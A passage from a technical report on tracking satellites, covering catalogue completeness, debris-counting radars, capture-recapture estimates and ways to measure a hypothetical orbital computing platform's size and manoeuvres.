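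Horstmann (2025) reported in *PULSE*, a presentation on ESA's population model, that the US network had found 19 fragments of Intelsat 33E, a communications satellite in geostationary orbit, by January 2025. The company ExoAnalytic had reported 500 fragments larger than 10 cm. Most of those 500 were probably below the catalogue's size cut-off at that altitude.

Two Atlas V stages of the same type, in similar orbits, broke up within two weeks of each other in 2019, yet the catalogue lists one fragment from the first and 214 from the second. The two clouds may have contained fragments of different sizes, but so large a difference suggests that completeness also depends on how much effort the catalogue's operators put into a particular event.

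### Radars that count without tracking

NASA's main source of data on low-orbit debris between about 5 mm and 30 cm is the Haystack Ultrawideband Satellite Imaging Radar (HUSIR) in Massachusetts, according to NASA's *Radar Measurements*. Operators sample the debris by pointing the radar in a fixed direction and recording whatever crosses the beam. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) reports that HUSIR detects objects down to 2 to 3 cm throughout low orbit, and down to 5 to 7 mm at altitudes below 1,000 km. A second radar, at Goldstone in California, detects objects down to 2 to 3 mm at those lower altitudes.

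Analysts convert the number of detections into a flux, the rate at which objects pass through each square metre:

flux = detections ÷ (observing time × surface area of the beam's sides)

Analysts calculate a separate flux for each layer of low orbit, using only the part of the radar beam between two chosen altitudes. Objects cross the beam too quickly for the radar to measure an accurate orbit, so analysts assume that each orbit is circular and estimate its altitude and inclination from the object's distance and its speed towards or away from the radar.

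These orbits are too rough to give NASA custody of the objects, but the surveys show roughly how many objects a complete catalogue would contain. NASA has used three radars for such surveys over more than three decades. Ostrom and Kennedy note in *A New Statistical Estimate of the Radar Coverage* that each radar covers its own range of altitudes and inclinations and has its own size limit.

A survey can also reveal debris of unknown origin. In mid-2024 HUSIR began detecting a new cloud of small objects below 500 km, in orbits tilted about 88 degrees to the equator, and the cloud was still there in 2025. No known break-up matches its time and place. NASA suspects that some object is shedding material at low speed.

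Sensitive radars are much less useful for counting large satellites. Strong echoes overload Goldstone's receiver, so a working satellite can look like a small piece of debris. In 2025 NASA stopped its regular Goldstone observations between 500 and 584 km because analysts could not distinguish Starlink satellites from fragments.

A random sample cannot rule out a single missing satellite. If researchers check n large objects and find them all in the catalogue, they can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the catalogue misses less than about 3 ÷ n of such objects. Checking 3,000 objects would put that limit at 0.1 per cent. The public catalogue has 20,360 working and dead satellites, so up to about 20 could be missing.

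### How firm the population estimates are

ESA's population model, MASTER, combines known objects with simulated debris from past break-ups, and ESA checks the results against surveys. Its estimates can change substantially, even for a past date. Horstmann compared two versions of the model for November 2016 and found that the number of objects larger than 10 cm crossing low orbit fell from 26,046 in the older version to 18,897 in the newer one, a drop of 27 per cent. One reason was that ESA had added fewer fragments to make up for those it thought the catalogue was missing, and had relied more on fragments that networks had reported. For an unchanged catalogue, this revision would raise estimated completeness in low orbit by more than a third.

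The estimate for all orbits barely changed, from 34,017 to 34,410, so the number of objects that never come down into low orbit must have risen from 7,971 to 15,513. The catalogues now look more complete at low altitudes and much less complete at high ones than under the older model.

Estimates for smaller debris differ even more. The Office of Space Commerce puts the number of objects larger than 1 cm at about 600,000, less than half of ESA's figure. These disagreements matter for collision risk but have little bearing on the reference platform. Models can be used to estimate how many fragments an explosion produced, but not to predict the launch of an extra satellite.

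### Comparing two catalogues

Analysts can also estimate what is missing by comparing two catalogues, using a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. Suppose researchers catch and mark n₁ fish, release them and later catch n₂ fish, of which m have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, the marked share of that catch, m ÷ n₂, should equal the marked share of the whole population, n₁ ÷ N. The size of the population is then

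N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

For satellites, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of objects in the two catalogues, and m is the number that appear in both.

LeoLabs says that its catalogue contains 99.3 per cent of the US government's public catalogue. LeoLabs has just over 26,000 objects, all in low orbit, while the public catalogue has more than 35,000 in all orbits, so the claim must refer to objects in low orbit. LeoLabs does not give the number that the two catalogues share. If the public catalogue has 25,000 suitable objects, the overlap is 24,825 and

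N = 25,000 × 26,000 ÷ 24,825 ≈ 26,183

Together the two catalogues would list 26,175 different objects, so only about eight would be missing from both.

That result is far too optimistic, because the formula works only if an object's presence in one catalogue makes it no more likely to be in the other, and here it almost certainly does. Both networks use radar, so both easily detect large objects and tend to miss the same small ones. LeoLabs can use published orbits to decide where to point its radars, and it has a commercial reason to look for objects in the public catalogue because it advertises how closely its own matches. Both catalogues may also omit some of the same sensitive satellites. All of this makes the overlap m larger than it would be by chance, which makes N too small.

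The size of the error depends on how good LeoLabs is at finding objects that the public catalogue lacks. In the example, it has 1,175 of them. If p is the probability that it finds such an object, then

objects missing from both = 1,175 × (1 − p) ÷ p

The capture-recapture formula assumes that p is 99.3 per cent, the same as for objects on the public list, which gives eight missing objects. If p were 50 per cent, 1,175 would be missing, and if it were 10 per cent, 10,575 would be. Nothing in the two catalogues shows which value is right. The 99.3 per cent figure is good evidence that LeoLabs can track what the Space Force has published, but very weak evidence about what both have missed.

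A comparison between networks that share no data would be more informative, especially if one used radars and the other telescopes. Large objects would still be easier for both to find, so analysts should make a separate estimate for each range of sizes.

### Does much computing need much area?

None of these methods can rule out a single hidden platform. The argument that a computing platform powerful enough to matter could not stay uncatalogued instead depends on four claims: a lot of computing requires a large area, an object with that area is far above detection limits, searches cover every orbit often enough, and analysts follow up new objects. All four must be true for the platform's particular orbit and design.

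A nuclear reactor would replace the reference platform's 440-square-metre solar array, but the platform would still need its 120 square metres of radiator, plus more to cool the reactor. More efficient chips would shrink both the array and the radiator. However, a tenfold improvement would still leave a 44-square-metre array, and many owners would use the improvement to do more computing instead of building a smaller satellite.

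An owner could also split the computing among many small satellites. At an efficiency of 25 per cent, matching the reference platform's average of 120 kW would take these numbers:

| Solar panel on each satellite | Power per satellite | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm × 10 cm | 3.4 W | about 35,300 |
| 50 cm × 50 cm | 85 W | about 1,400 |
| 1 m × 1 m | 340 W | about 350 |

The usual limit for tracking objects in low orbit is about 10 cm. An owner who kept every satellite below that size would need as many satellites as there are objects in the entire public catalogue, and none would have nearly enough power for a modern AI processor. If the owner used fewer, larger satellites, sensors would track each one and it would appear in the catalogue, though it might attract little attention, particularly if it belonged to a declared constellation.

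Splitting is a more serious objection in geostationary orbit, where the cut-off is between 50 and 100 cm. A few hundred satellites with panels of about a square metre could each be close to the cut-off. But the owner would have to deliver them to a region that, according to ESA, receives only a few dozen new payloads a year. The satellites would also need fast links to work on one problem together. The server version of Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 W, which requires about 2 square metres of panel. By the sphere formula, even a satellite with one such processor would be about magnitude 14.4, slightly brighter than the level at which most objects in the DebrisWatch survey had a catalogue match.

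### Is a large area always easy to detect?

An owner could try to make a large platform look small by using surfaces that deflect or absorb radar and materials that reflect little sunlight. In low orbit, the platform's radar echo would have to be about 12,700 times weaker to match that of a 10 cm sphere. The reduction would have to hold toward every radar that might observe the platform, at wavelengths from about 10 cm to 2 m, while its solar array turned to follow the Sun.

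The margin is smaller in geostationary orbit, where the platform would have to become only about 360 times fainter to reach magnitude 15. Keeping a flat array edge-on to the telescope might provide much of that dimming. But a working array faces the Sun, and around local midnight the Sun is on the far side of the Earth from the satellite, so the array also faces the telescopes on the ground below. The owner could turn the array away during those hours, but the platform would then lose power for computing every night.

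### Does anyone search every orbit?

A platform at 600 km would probably cross a radar fence within days, and networks of telescopes watch the geostationary belt every night. Highly elliptical orbits get less attention. A satellite in a 12-hour orbit between about 530 and 39,800 km spends only 25 minutes of each orbit below 2,000 km. If its orbit is like those of Russia's Molniya satellites, this low pass is over the far south, where there are few radars. For most of the orbit it is too far away for an ordinary search radar to detect, and it may be well outside the strip of sky where telescopes look for geostationary satellites.

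Even when a telescope detects an object, the observations may give a misleading orbit. Blake and colleagues found that, in a short series of observations, an object near the top of an elliptical orbit can look like one in a higher circular orbit. Analysts who relied on the wrong orbit would look for the object in the wrong place the next night.

The platform would still be bright, at about magnitude 9 near the top of its orbit, and it would stay high over the northern hemisphere for hours. A small telescope that happened to detect it could observe it long enough to distinguish the two kinds of orbit. The public catalogue is missing many fragments of the Atlas V stages, but it includes the stages themselves, which were much smaller than the reference platform. However, analysts had the advantage of knowing about those launches.

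The argument is weakest on coverage of unusual elliptical orbits. A satellite in such an orbit might stay uncatalogued for weeks or months if its owner also disguised the launch. However, it would pass through the Earth's radiation belts on every circuit, which would damage its computing electronics and shorten their life.

### Does anyone follow up new objects?

The U.S. Space Force's *18th Space Defense Squadron* lists detecting launches and maintaining custody of all objects in orbit among the squadron's duties. The 2,056 lost objects in the public catalogue show that the squadron does not maintain custody of everything, but nearly all of them are debris. The missing Atlas V fragments are also evidence that a network can detect objects that the public catalogue omits.

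New satellites are a more relevant test. Analysts usually have a first orbit within hours of a launch, but the first public orbits from recent shared launches took up to 29 days to appear. An owner could exploit such a delay only briefly, since 30 days is 1.6 per cent of a five-year working life. Commercial customers might have the orbit much sooner, since LeoLabs says it delivers first orbits within hours to days of a launch.

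Follow-up can be fast even when nobody expects a new object. On 27 August 2026 the upper stage of a Chinese Long March 6C rocket broke up, two days after delivering seven satellites. LeoLabs' software flagged a cluster of objects near the stage during a pass over Western Australia, and a later pass over New Zealand confirmed the break-up, according to FODNews' *Chinese Long March 6C Upper Stage Fragments Into Hundreds of Pieces* (2026). The change was easier to notice because the radars were already tracking the stage, which would not be true of an unannounced satellite. But a 70 m satellite is a collision hazard to everything at its altitude, so analysts would have a reason to work out its orbit even if they didn't care about its purpose.

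## Size: what echoes, brightness, drag and images reveal

Analysts learn little about a satellite's size from its orbit, so they need other measurements. Size matters for a computing platform because the area of its solar array limits the power available to its processors. But people use the word "size" for four different quantities:

- The radar cross-section measures how strongly an object reflects a particular radar's signal.
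- The reflecting area is an object's physical area multiplied by its albedo. It determines how bright the object looks through a telescope.
- The area-to-mass ratio determines how strongly air and sunlight push an object.
- The physical dimensions are length, width and height, which analysts can measure properly only from an image.

The reference platform has a 70 m span, a 440-square-metre array and a mass of about 2 tonnes, so we can check how close each method would come to the right answer.

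### Radar cross-section

How a metal sphere's echo varies with its size depends on the radar's wavelength. If the sphere is much smaller than the wavelength, the echo grows with the sixth power of its diameter, so doubling the diameter makes the echo 64 times as strong. If the sphere is much larger, its radar cross-section equals its geometric cross-section, and doubling the diameter quadruples the echo. Between these extremes, in the resonance regime, waves that travel round the sphere interfere with waves that bounce off its front, so the echo rises and falls as the sphere gets bigger. Headstream, Manis and colleagues point out in *Measuring Radar Cross Section of Common Spacecraft Materials* that one echo strength can therefore fit several sizes.

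NASA's Size Estimation Model smooths out these ups and downs. Baars and Hall, in *Processing Space Fence Radar Cross-Section Data to Produce Size and Mass Estimates*, give its equations, in which z is the radar cross-section divided by the square of the wavelength λ:

size = λ × √(4z ÷ π), if z is above 5

size = λ × (4z ÷ 9π⁵)^(1/6), if z is below 0.03

At a wavelength of 10 cm, close to that of Space Fence, the small-object equation applies up to about 2 cm and the large-object equation from about 25 cm. Between these limits, analysts read the size from a table. Size in the model means characteristic length, the average of an object's longest dimensions in three perpendicular directions. The reference platform has a span of 70 m, a height of 20 m and an array about 6 m wide, so its characteristic length is 32 m.

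NASA built the model from laboratory measurements of 39 objects in 1990 and 1991. Most were fragments from impact tests, and the rest were simulated debris. NASA is preparing an update using fragments of DebriSat, a realistic model satellite that researchers destroyed in a laboratory in 2014. Both versions are meant for estimating the size of debris, which is a very different target from a working satellite with large flat panels.

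A flat panel reflects radio waves much as a mirror reflects light. When it faces the radar directly, it sends back a narrow, very strong beam, and its radar cross-section is 4π × area² ÷ λ², where λ is the wavelength. When the panel tilts, most of the beam misses the radar. The table shows the effect for a flat metal plate of 1 square metre at a wavelength of 10 cm, using a standard approximation for the tilted cases.

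| Tilt of the plate | Radar cross-section, at most | Size from NASA's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (face-on) | about 1,260 m² | 40 m |
| 10° | about 10 m² | 3.6 m |
| 30° | about 1 m² | 1.1 m |

Headstream and colleagues measured this dependence on angle by turning plates and rods in one-degree steps in a test chamber. The echo from a sphere stayed constant, while a plate of similar characteristic length gave a stronger echo face-on than nearly edge-on. A carbon-fibre rod's echo fell to the noise level when the rod pointed at the radar. Material mattered less than angle. Carbon-fibre and copper rods of the same dimensions gave very similar echoes, although copper conducts electricity far better. Building a platform's frame from carbon fibre instead of metal would therefore do little to hide the platform from radar.

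Averaging many echoes from different angles improves size estimates. By May 2022, Baars and Hall had more than 45 million Space Fence observations of over 25,000 objects, or about 1,700 per object. They discarded data from the roughly 40 per cent of days on which the radar's reading for any of three calibration spheres in orbit was off by more than 1.5 decibels. They then converted each remaining echo into a size, averaged the results for each object and corrected them against satellites with known dimensions. The estimates were still accurate only to within about a factor of three.

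The satellites in that test were no more than 35 cm in radius, a hundredth of the reference platform's half-span, so the error for the platform could be larger. If the platform's radar cross-section averaged 100 square metres, the basic model would give a size of 11 m, about a third of the true value. Analysts could tell from the radar data that the platform was large, but not whether it was the size of a bus or an airliner.

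Users of the public catalogue get much less detail. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Data and Information Policy and User Agreement* (2025) describes the size information as "binned RCS" (radar cross-section), meaning a range instead of a measurement. Space-Track has three classes, and the largest covers everything above 1 square metre, so a metal sphere 1.2 m across is in the same class as the reference platform. CelesTrak has a field for the value in square metres but leaves it empty when it has no data. A customer of LeoLabs, which produces about 15,000 RCS values a day, could follow how an object's echo changes over time.

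### Brightness and light curves

A telescope measures how much sunlight an object reflects, so the brightness formula gives the object's albedo multiplied by its area. If the reference platform appeared at magnitude 8.6 in geostationary orbit, this product would be 44 square metres. Brightness alone would leave a tenfold range for the platform's area, from 88 square metres if its albedo were 0.5 to 880 square metres if its albedo were 0.05, which is typical of a very dark surface.

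Analysts can narrow the range if they know what kind of object they are observing. Solar cells are dark because they absorb most of the light that hits them. If analysts had reason to think that most of the visible surface was solar array, they might assume an albedo between 0.05 and 0.2, which would put the area between 220 and 880 square metres. The reasoning would be circular if they then used the brightness as evidence of a large array.

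The viewing angle adds another error because the formula assumes a sphere. A flat array that faces the Sun looks thinner as the phase angle grows, and is edge-on at 90 degrees. At 85 degrees, a matt plate reflects only about a third as much light towards the observer as the sphere formula predicts. This is a particular problem for a platform in a dawn-dusk orbit, which observers often see at phase angles near 90 degrees. Analysts can tell whether a plate or a sphere fits better by measuring brightness at many phase angles.

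A light curve is a graph of an object's brightness over time. A satellite that holds a steady attitude brightens and fades smoothly as the phase angle changes, while a tumbling one shows a repeating pattern. Short, bright flashes, called glints, suggest flat, mirror-like surfaces. A large difference between the curve's brightest and faintest points can indicate a long or flat shape, but a round object that is white on one side and black on the other also changes brightness as it turns, so the same curve can fit several combinations of shape and colour.

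An object that drifts across the camera's view during an exposure leaves a trail. The brightness along the trail gives a light curve covering those seconds, so observers can record rapid changes without taking many separate pictures. Blake and colleagues used this method on images of the geosynchronous region. Faint fragments varied proportionally more in brightness than bright, dead satellites and rocket stages, and many showed signs of rapid tumbling. For a computing platform, a steady light curve would suggest that someone was controlling its attitude. It would not determine the platform's area, because the curve shows only how the unknown product of albedo and visible area changes.

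### Area-to-mass ratio

Air drag slowly shrinks an orbit, and the rate gives an estimate of the satellite's area-to-mass ratio. For a nearly circular orbit,

loss of altitude per second = ρ × v × r × C × (area ÷ mass)

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the satellite's speed, r is its distance from the Earth's centre and C is its drag coefficient. The orbit supplies v and r. Baars and Hall assume a drag coefficient between 2.1 and 2.9. Air density is much less certain, because at 600 km it can change more than tenfold between quiet and active periods of the Sun.

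The reference platform has an area of 440 square metres and a mass of 2 tonnes, so its area-to-mass ratio is 0.22 square metres per kilogram. Compact satellites usually have a ratio of 0.01 or 0.02. The International Space Station's ratio is about 0.006, counting only its solar arrays, which cover about 2,500 square metres, and a mass of around 420 tonnes. In air with a density of 10⁻¹³ kg per cubic metre, the reference platform would lose about 250 m of altitude a day if its array met the air face-on, while a compact satellite with a ratio of 0.015 would lose about 17 m.

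A high area-to-mass ratio shows that an object has a lot of surface for its mass, not that it is large. Loose pieces of insulating foil can exceed 1 square metre per kilogram. SpaceX's communications satellites also have big, light solar arrays. Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, gives spans of about 30 m for the Starlink V2 Mini and 60 m for the V3, compared with more than 75 m for the enlarged AI1. Seen face-on, the V2 Mini probably has a ratio well above 0.1 square metres per kilogram.

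A failed Starlink satellite shows how accurate the drag method can be. Starlink-35956 malfunctioned on 17 December 2025 and began to tumble. *Starlink's First Space Debris Event* (2026) reports that by 2 January the satellite had fallen more than 50 km, to an altitude of 365 km. If the air density along its path was between 3 and 6 × 10⁻¹² kg per cubic metre, the equation gives an area-to-mass ratio between about 0.05 and 0.09 square metres per kg. The satellite's design suggests a similar ratio. A tumbling flat plate presents, on average, half the area of one side, so 100 square metres of panels on a satellite of 600 to 800 kg would give 0.06 to 0.08.

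The drag term B* in published element sets also depends on area and mass, and anyone can convert it:

area ÷ mass = 12.74 × B* ÷ C

The constant comes from the reference air density in the SGP4 model. Satcat's *STARLINK-35956, 66629* lists a B* of 0.0043 for the same satellite after it fell to about 280 km. With a drag coefficient of 2.5, that gives a ratio of 0.022, a quarter to half of the estimate from its actual descent. SGP4 assumes an atmosphere that doesn't respond to the Sun, so B* has to change with the real air density. The calculation that produces an element set also puts other errors into B*, including the effects of thrust. A satellite that is slowly raising its orbit can even have a negative B*. Changes in B* can still help analysts notice that an object has changed, but a single published value is not a reliable basis for calculating its area.

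At high altitudes, where there is almost no air, analysts can use the pressure of sunlight instead. It accelerates a satellite by

acceleration = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ × k × (area ÷ mass)

in metres per second squared. The factor k is 1 for a flat surface that absorbs all the light and 2 for a perfect mirror facing the Sun. An absorbing reference platform would accelerate at about a ten-millionth of the Earth's surface gravity. In a circular geostationary orbit, that would lower the orbit's nearest point by about 1.8 km in the first day, compared with about 120 m for the compact satellite. Telescopes can measure such a change within days, and k introduces at most a factor of two.

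Both methods work less well in the reference platform's dawn-dusk orbit. The Sun shines on this orbit almost from the side, so an array that faces the Sun flies nearly edge-on to the air. The angle between the Sun's direction and the perpendicular to the orbital plane varies over the year from nearly zero to about 31 degrees. Averaged over an orbit, the array would therefore present at most about 145 square metres to the air, so the apparent ratio would be no more than about 0.07. When the angle is close to zero, the array would present almost no area. An analyst who mistook the apparent ratio for the full one would underestimate the array's area by a factor of at least 3.

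Sunlight doesn't help much either, because most of its push is at right angles to the orbital plane, and a steady push in that direction shifts the platform's path by less than a metre. The part of the push within the plane changes the shape of the orbit by at most about 60 m a day. Good radars could detect a change of that size over several days if the owner fired no thrusters in the meantime.

### Radar images

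A radar can also produce a picture of a satellite, using a technique called inverse synthetic aperture radar (ISAR). It sends a series of pulses while following the satellite across the sky. Echoes from the farther parts of the satellite return later, which gives one dimension of the picture. The satellite also turns relative to the radar as it passes, so some parts approach while others recede, and the differences in Doppler shift give the other dimension.

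The two resolutions depend on different things:

resolution in distance = speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

resolution across the line of sight = wavelength ÷ (2 × angle turned, in radians)

A radar bandwidth of 2.8 GHz gives a resolution of about 5 cm along the line of sight. To get the same resolution across it at 10 GHz, the target has to turn about 17 degrees. *Persistent feature reconstruction of resident space objects* (2025) describes a design for a satellite-mounted imaging radar that would work at 75 or 300 GHz and come within 100 km of its targets. Higher frequencies require less turning, and at 300 GHz the target would need to turn only about half a degree.

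Germany has two of the best-documented imaging radars. *Future Radar-Based SSA Capabilities Facing the New Space Race* (Peichl, Anger and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, IoSiS, an experimental radar at Weilheim in Bavaria with a bandwidth of 2.8 GHz. IoSiS imaged the International Space Station at resolutions of 50 cm and 5 cm. The 50 cm image showed only the station's general structure, while the 5 cm image showed details such as the metal frames supporting the solar panels. IoSiS can image satellites out to about 800 km, so it could image the reference platform when it was more than about 46 degrees above the radar's horizon.

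The larger German radar, TIRA, has a 34 m dish, and Peichl and colleagues put its resolution at under 10 cm. HUSIR, the American radar that also counts debris, can in theory reach 2 to 3 cm. According to Fraunhofer FHR's *Radar Imaging and Analysis of Orbital Objects*, TIRA's images show a satellite's shape, structure and rotation, and Fraunhofer uses the radar to support Germany's military and civil Space Situational Awareness Centre. Fraunhofer FHR's *High‑Resolution Imaging of Space Objects* warns that current systems will soon be too coarse to detect critical details reliably, and the institute is upgrading TIRA. Coarse resolution is a problem for small modern satellites, but a 70 m span would cover about 700 resolution cells at 10 cm, ample for measuring its size.

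A radar image still needs careful interpretation. It flattens a three-dimensional satellite into distance and sideways position, so parts can appear in unexpected places. Smooth panels may be missing because they reflect the pulses away from the radar, leaving only their edges and frames visible. The sideways scale is wrong if analysts misjudge how fast the satellite is turning. Peichl and colleagues propose spreading many receivers over a wide area to make a three-dimensional image. In their simulation, one transmitter and 71 receivers along a 30 km line achieved a resolution of about 7 cm for a small satellite at 780 km, but nobody has built the full system.

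### Photographs taken by other satellites

Ground telescopes look through moving air, which limits the detail they can resolve. A camera in orbit avoids this problem and can get much closer to the object. Most published examples come from two companies. Vantor (2025), formerly Maxar Intelligence, uses its own Earth-imaging satellites. HEO, an Australian company, uses partners' Earth-imaging satellites and its own cameras on other spacecraft.

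Vantor's WorldView-3 satellite photographed Starlink-35956 on 18 December 2025, the day after it failed. The picture was taken from 241 km away at a resolution of 12 cm, according to the company's December account. Starlink-35956 was mostly intact, although *Doomed SpaceX Starlink satellite photographed from orbit* (2025) reports that it had released a few pieces of debris. Vantor said it took the image over Alaska, but calculations in *Starlink's First Space Debris Event* indicate that the encounter more likely happened near the South Pole. A buyer who wants to use such a picture as evidence should therefore also ask for the exact time and the camera's position.

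Companies can photograph a satellite without its owner's help. *Vantor wins intelligence agency contract to monitor space objects* (Erwin, 2026) includes a Vantor image of a Chinese radar satellite with its large antenna unfolded. HEO displays an image of Russia's Kondor-FKA 2, and its software shows measurements of a satellite's solar arrays and tumbling rate. HEO reports more than 4,000 successful imaging missions in *Building the Information Layer for Space* (2025).

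Resolution depends heavily on distance. Vantor advertises a resolution of under 10 cm from "hundreds of kilometers away", but WorldView-3 would have to be within about 200 km to achieve it, based on scaling from the Starlink picture. HEO's largest camera, Adler, has a much smaller aperture, and each of its pixels covers 22 cm at 100 km.

| System | Method | Resolution | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
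| HUSIR | Ground radar | 2–3 cm | Theoretical limit |
| IoSiS | Ground radar | 5 cm | Achieved on the International Space Station |
| TIRA | Ground radar | Under 10 cm | Expected with the current radar |
| WorldView-3 | Camera in orbit | 12 cm | Achieved from 241 km |
| Adler | Camera in orbit | 22 cm per pixel | At 100 km |

The reference platform is in a convenient orbit for these cameras because many Earth-imaging satellites also fly in sun-synchronous orbits at similar altitudes, and all such orbits cross near the poles. But an operator has to know the platform's orbit well enough to predict when it will pass within range, so photography is of little use for finding an unknown satellite.

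Access is a bigger obstacle than resolution. Vantor's customers include the Space Force and the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which awarded it a $2.3 million contract for information on objects in low orbit. The Journal of Space Commerce's *Expanded Agreement Announced Between HEO and Satellogic* reports that HEO has exclusive rights to photograph other spacecraft with the satellites of Satellogic, an Earth-imaging company. American operators also need a government licence. HEO launched the first camera for photographing spacecraft that the US regulator had authorised above 800 km, and it did not plan to begin imaging in geostationary orbit until late 2026. An inspectorate could buy pictures, but a government might be able to stop a company under its jurisdiction from photographing a sensitive satellite.

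### The reference platform's size from all four methods

Suppose analysts observe the reference platform in its dawn-dusk orbit without knowing what it is. This table shows what they might conclude from each method on its own.

| Evidence | Estimate | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Average radar cross-section of 100 m² | About 11 m across, compared with a true characteristic length of 32 m | Panel angle, and a model made for debris |
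| Reflecting area of 44 m² | Physical area of 88 to 880 m² | Unknown albedo |
| Drag | At most about 0.07 m²/kg, compared with a true 0.22 | Array nearly edge-on to the air |
| Photograph at 12 cm resolution | Array about 70 m by 6.3 m, or 440 m² | Viewing angle |

Without a photograph or radar image, combining the other three methods still leaves a wide range of possible sizes and masses. Even in geostationary orbit, where the pressure of sunlight would give a good area-to-mass ratio, uncertainty in albedo would leave the area between 88 and 880 square metres, and therefore the mass between 400 and 4,000 kg. Analysts could be confident that the object was a big, light satellite with large panels, but they could not distinguish the reference platform from a large communications satellite.

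A photograph gives an area that doesn't depend on albedo. At 12 cm resolution, the array would be about 580 pixels long and 52 wide, so misplacing its edges by a pixel or two would change the area by only a few per cent. Analysts would also have to correct for the angle of view. A working array normally faces the Sun, whose direction they know, so they could calculate how much the array is foreshortened in the picture. A second photograph from another direction would test whether the array was facing the Sun. With good pictures, a total error of 5 to 10 per cent in the array's area seems realistic.

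Dividing the reflecting area by the photographed area gives an albedo of 0.1, which is consistent with dark solar cells. Analysts can use the panel's size and angle to calculate the area it presents to the air, then estimate its mass from the drag. They can reduce the error in air density by observing a satellite of known size and mass at a similar altitude. The mass would still be the least certain result, perhaps uncertain by half in low orbit, and by more when the panel is almost exactly edge-on to the air. For comparison, the mass estimates that Baars and Hall made from radar echoes and drag could be four times too high or ten times too low.

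Analysts could use images to settle the area of AI1's original array, which SpaceX's published figures leave open. Quartz (2026) reported an output of 250 watts per square metre for the array, which would make its area 600 square metres instead of 440. Across a 70 m span, the larger array would be about 8.6 m wide and the smaller one 6.3 m, a difference of 19 pixels at 12 cm resolution. Estimating the array's power output would add a larger error, because a photograph does not show how efficient its cells are.

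### Folded arrays, tumbling and close formations

A satellite usually reaches orbit with its array folded. If the folded reference platform presented only 10 square metres, its area-to-mass ratio would be 0.005. Unfolding the array would make the ratio 44 times as high and, at the same albedo, could make the platform about 4 magnitudes brighter. Measurements from before and after would give analysts a good clue, but an automatic system might discard it. Baars and Hall assume that an object's size doesn't change, so their software removes months in which the object's echoes are inconsistent with the rest.

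An owner could also unfold only part of the array, or keep it folded until the platform was needed. HEO says its images reveal undeployed solar panels, but they may not show how large a folded panel will be once it opens. Mass is a better warning, since a dense object of 2 tonnes could contain a lot of folded structure. The platform could not run its processors at full power on solar energy until the array was open.

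Tumbling makes brightness and radar echoes vary, and it can prevent radar imaging. Peichl and colleagues could not image a tumbling Chinese Long March 2F rocket stage because the IoSiS radar did not send pulses often enough for the stage's rotation. They instead plotted how the distances to its reflecting parts changed, and found a rotation period of about 20 seconds. Imaging a 70 m platform turning at that rate would require at least 1,500 pulses a second at a wavelength of 3 cm. Rotation would be much less of a problem for a camera with a very short exposure.

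Several satellites flying close together can look like one large satellite. Turbulent air commonly blurs a telescope's image by about one arcsecond, or 5 m at a distance of 1,000 km but about 170 m at geostationary distance. Two arrays of 220 square metres, 100 m apart in geostationary orbit, could therefore appear as one point as bright as the reference platform. Analysts can also credit one satellite's observations to its neighbour, which would corrupt both orbits and any area-to-mass ratio calculated from them. Satcat lists this "cross-tagging" as one reason why objects stay out of the public catalogue.

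Close formations are a realistic design for orbital computing, since Google's Project Suncatcher would fly satellites a few hundred metres apart or less so that they could exchange data quickly. Radars with fine range resolution could separate the satellites whenever their distances from the radar differed. A photograph at 12 cm resolution would also separate them, but the operator would have to check that it showed the whole formation before adding up the area.

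## Manoeuvres: what can be seen of a satellite changing its orbit

A satellite manoeuvres by firing its thrusters, which changes its velocity and therefore its orbit. Engineers measure the size of a manoeuvre as delta-v, the change in velocity in metres per second, which also determines how much propellant the satellite uses. Most operators don't announce their manoeuvres, so analysts have to infer them from the new orbit.

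Orbits also change naturally, and Zhou, Armellin and colleagues (2025) list gravity, sunlight and air drag as the main causes in *Maneuver Detection via a Confidence Dominance Maneuver Indicator*. Drag gradually lowers a nearly circular orbit and never raises it, so a satellite that climbs has almost certainly used thrusters. A descent is harder to interpret because drag can also cause it, and drag lowers satellites much faster during a solar storm. Analysts can check whether other objects at the same altitude are also sinking faster. Sunlight mostly changes the shape of an orbit, at a roughly predictable rate. Measurement errors make an orbit appear to jump back and forth without a lasting change.

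### Estimating delta-v

A satellite's speed v depends on its distance r from the Earth's centre and its semi-major axis a:

v² = μ × (2 ÷ r − 1 ÷ a)

Here μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity. During a short burn the satellite hardly moves, so r stays the same and only v and a change. Differentiating gives 2v × Δv = μ × Δa ÷ a². In a nearly circular orbit μ equals v² × a, which leaves

Δv = (v ÷ 2a) × Δa

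At an altitude of 550 km, the orbital speed v is 7,585 m/s and the semi-major axis a is 6,928 km. A change of 100 m in the semi-major axis therefore corresponds to a velocity change of about 0.055 m/s.

This formula is for burns along the direction of flight. Tilting the orbit by an angle Δi takes

Δv = 2v × sin(Δi ÷ 2)

which is 132 m/s for a single degree at 550 km, as much as raising the whole orbit by about 240 km. Both formulas give minimum values, because an inefficient burn uses more delta-v for the same result and two opposite burns can cancel out.

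Even a tiny burn along the path becomes obvious if analysts wait, because the satellite now takes a slightly different time to go round. Over whole orbits, its shift from the predicted position is about

shift ≈ 3 × Δv × time

A burn of 0.055 m/s along the satellite's direction of travel moves it about 14 km from its predicted place in a day. The same burn made sideways makes it swing only about 50 m to either side of its old path, and the swing doesn't grow.

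### Jumps between element sets

The simplest detection method compares successive element sets and treats any jump above a fixed threshold as a manoeuvre, as Jankovic's filter did. A fixed threshold is crude because some satellites have noisier published orbits than others.

Buitrago Montenegro (2026), in *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612*, a study of one satellite's approach to another, instead sets the threshold from each satellite's own history:

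score = (x − median) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The quantity x is the change between two consecutive element sets, for example in semi-major axis or inclination. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of such changes from their median. A few large manoeuvres barely affect a median, so they don't inflate the estimate of ordinary noise. Buitrago Montenegro flagged any change with a score above 5 or below −5. The method can only narrow the time of a burn to the interval between two element sets, and it counts several burns in that interval as one.

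### Residuals against a predicted orbit

Analysts can also detect a manoeuvre before they have a new orbit. They predict where a sensor should observe the satellite, subtract the prediction from the actual measurement, and compare this difference, the residual, with the expected error. For a single measurement,

normalised residual = (observed − predicted)² ÷ (variance of prediction + variance of measurement)

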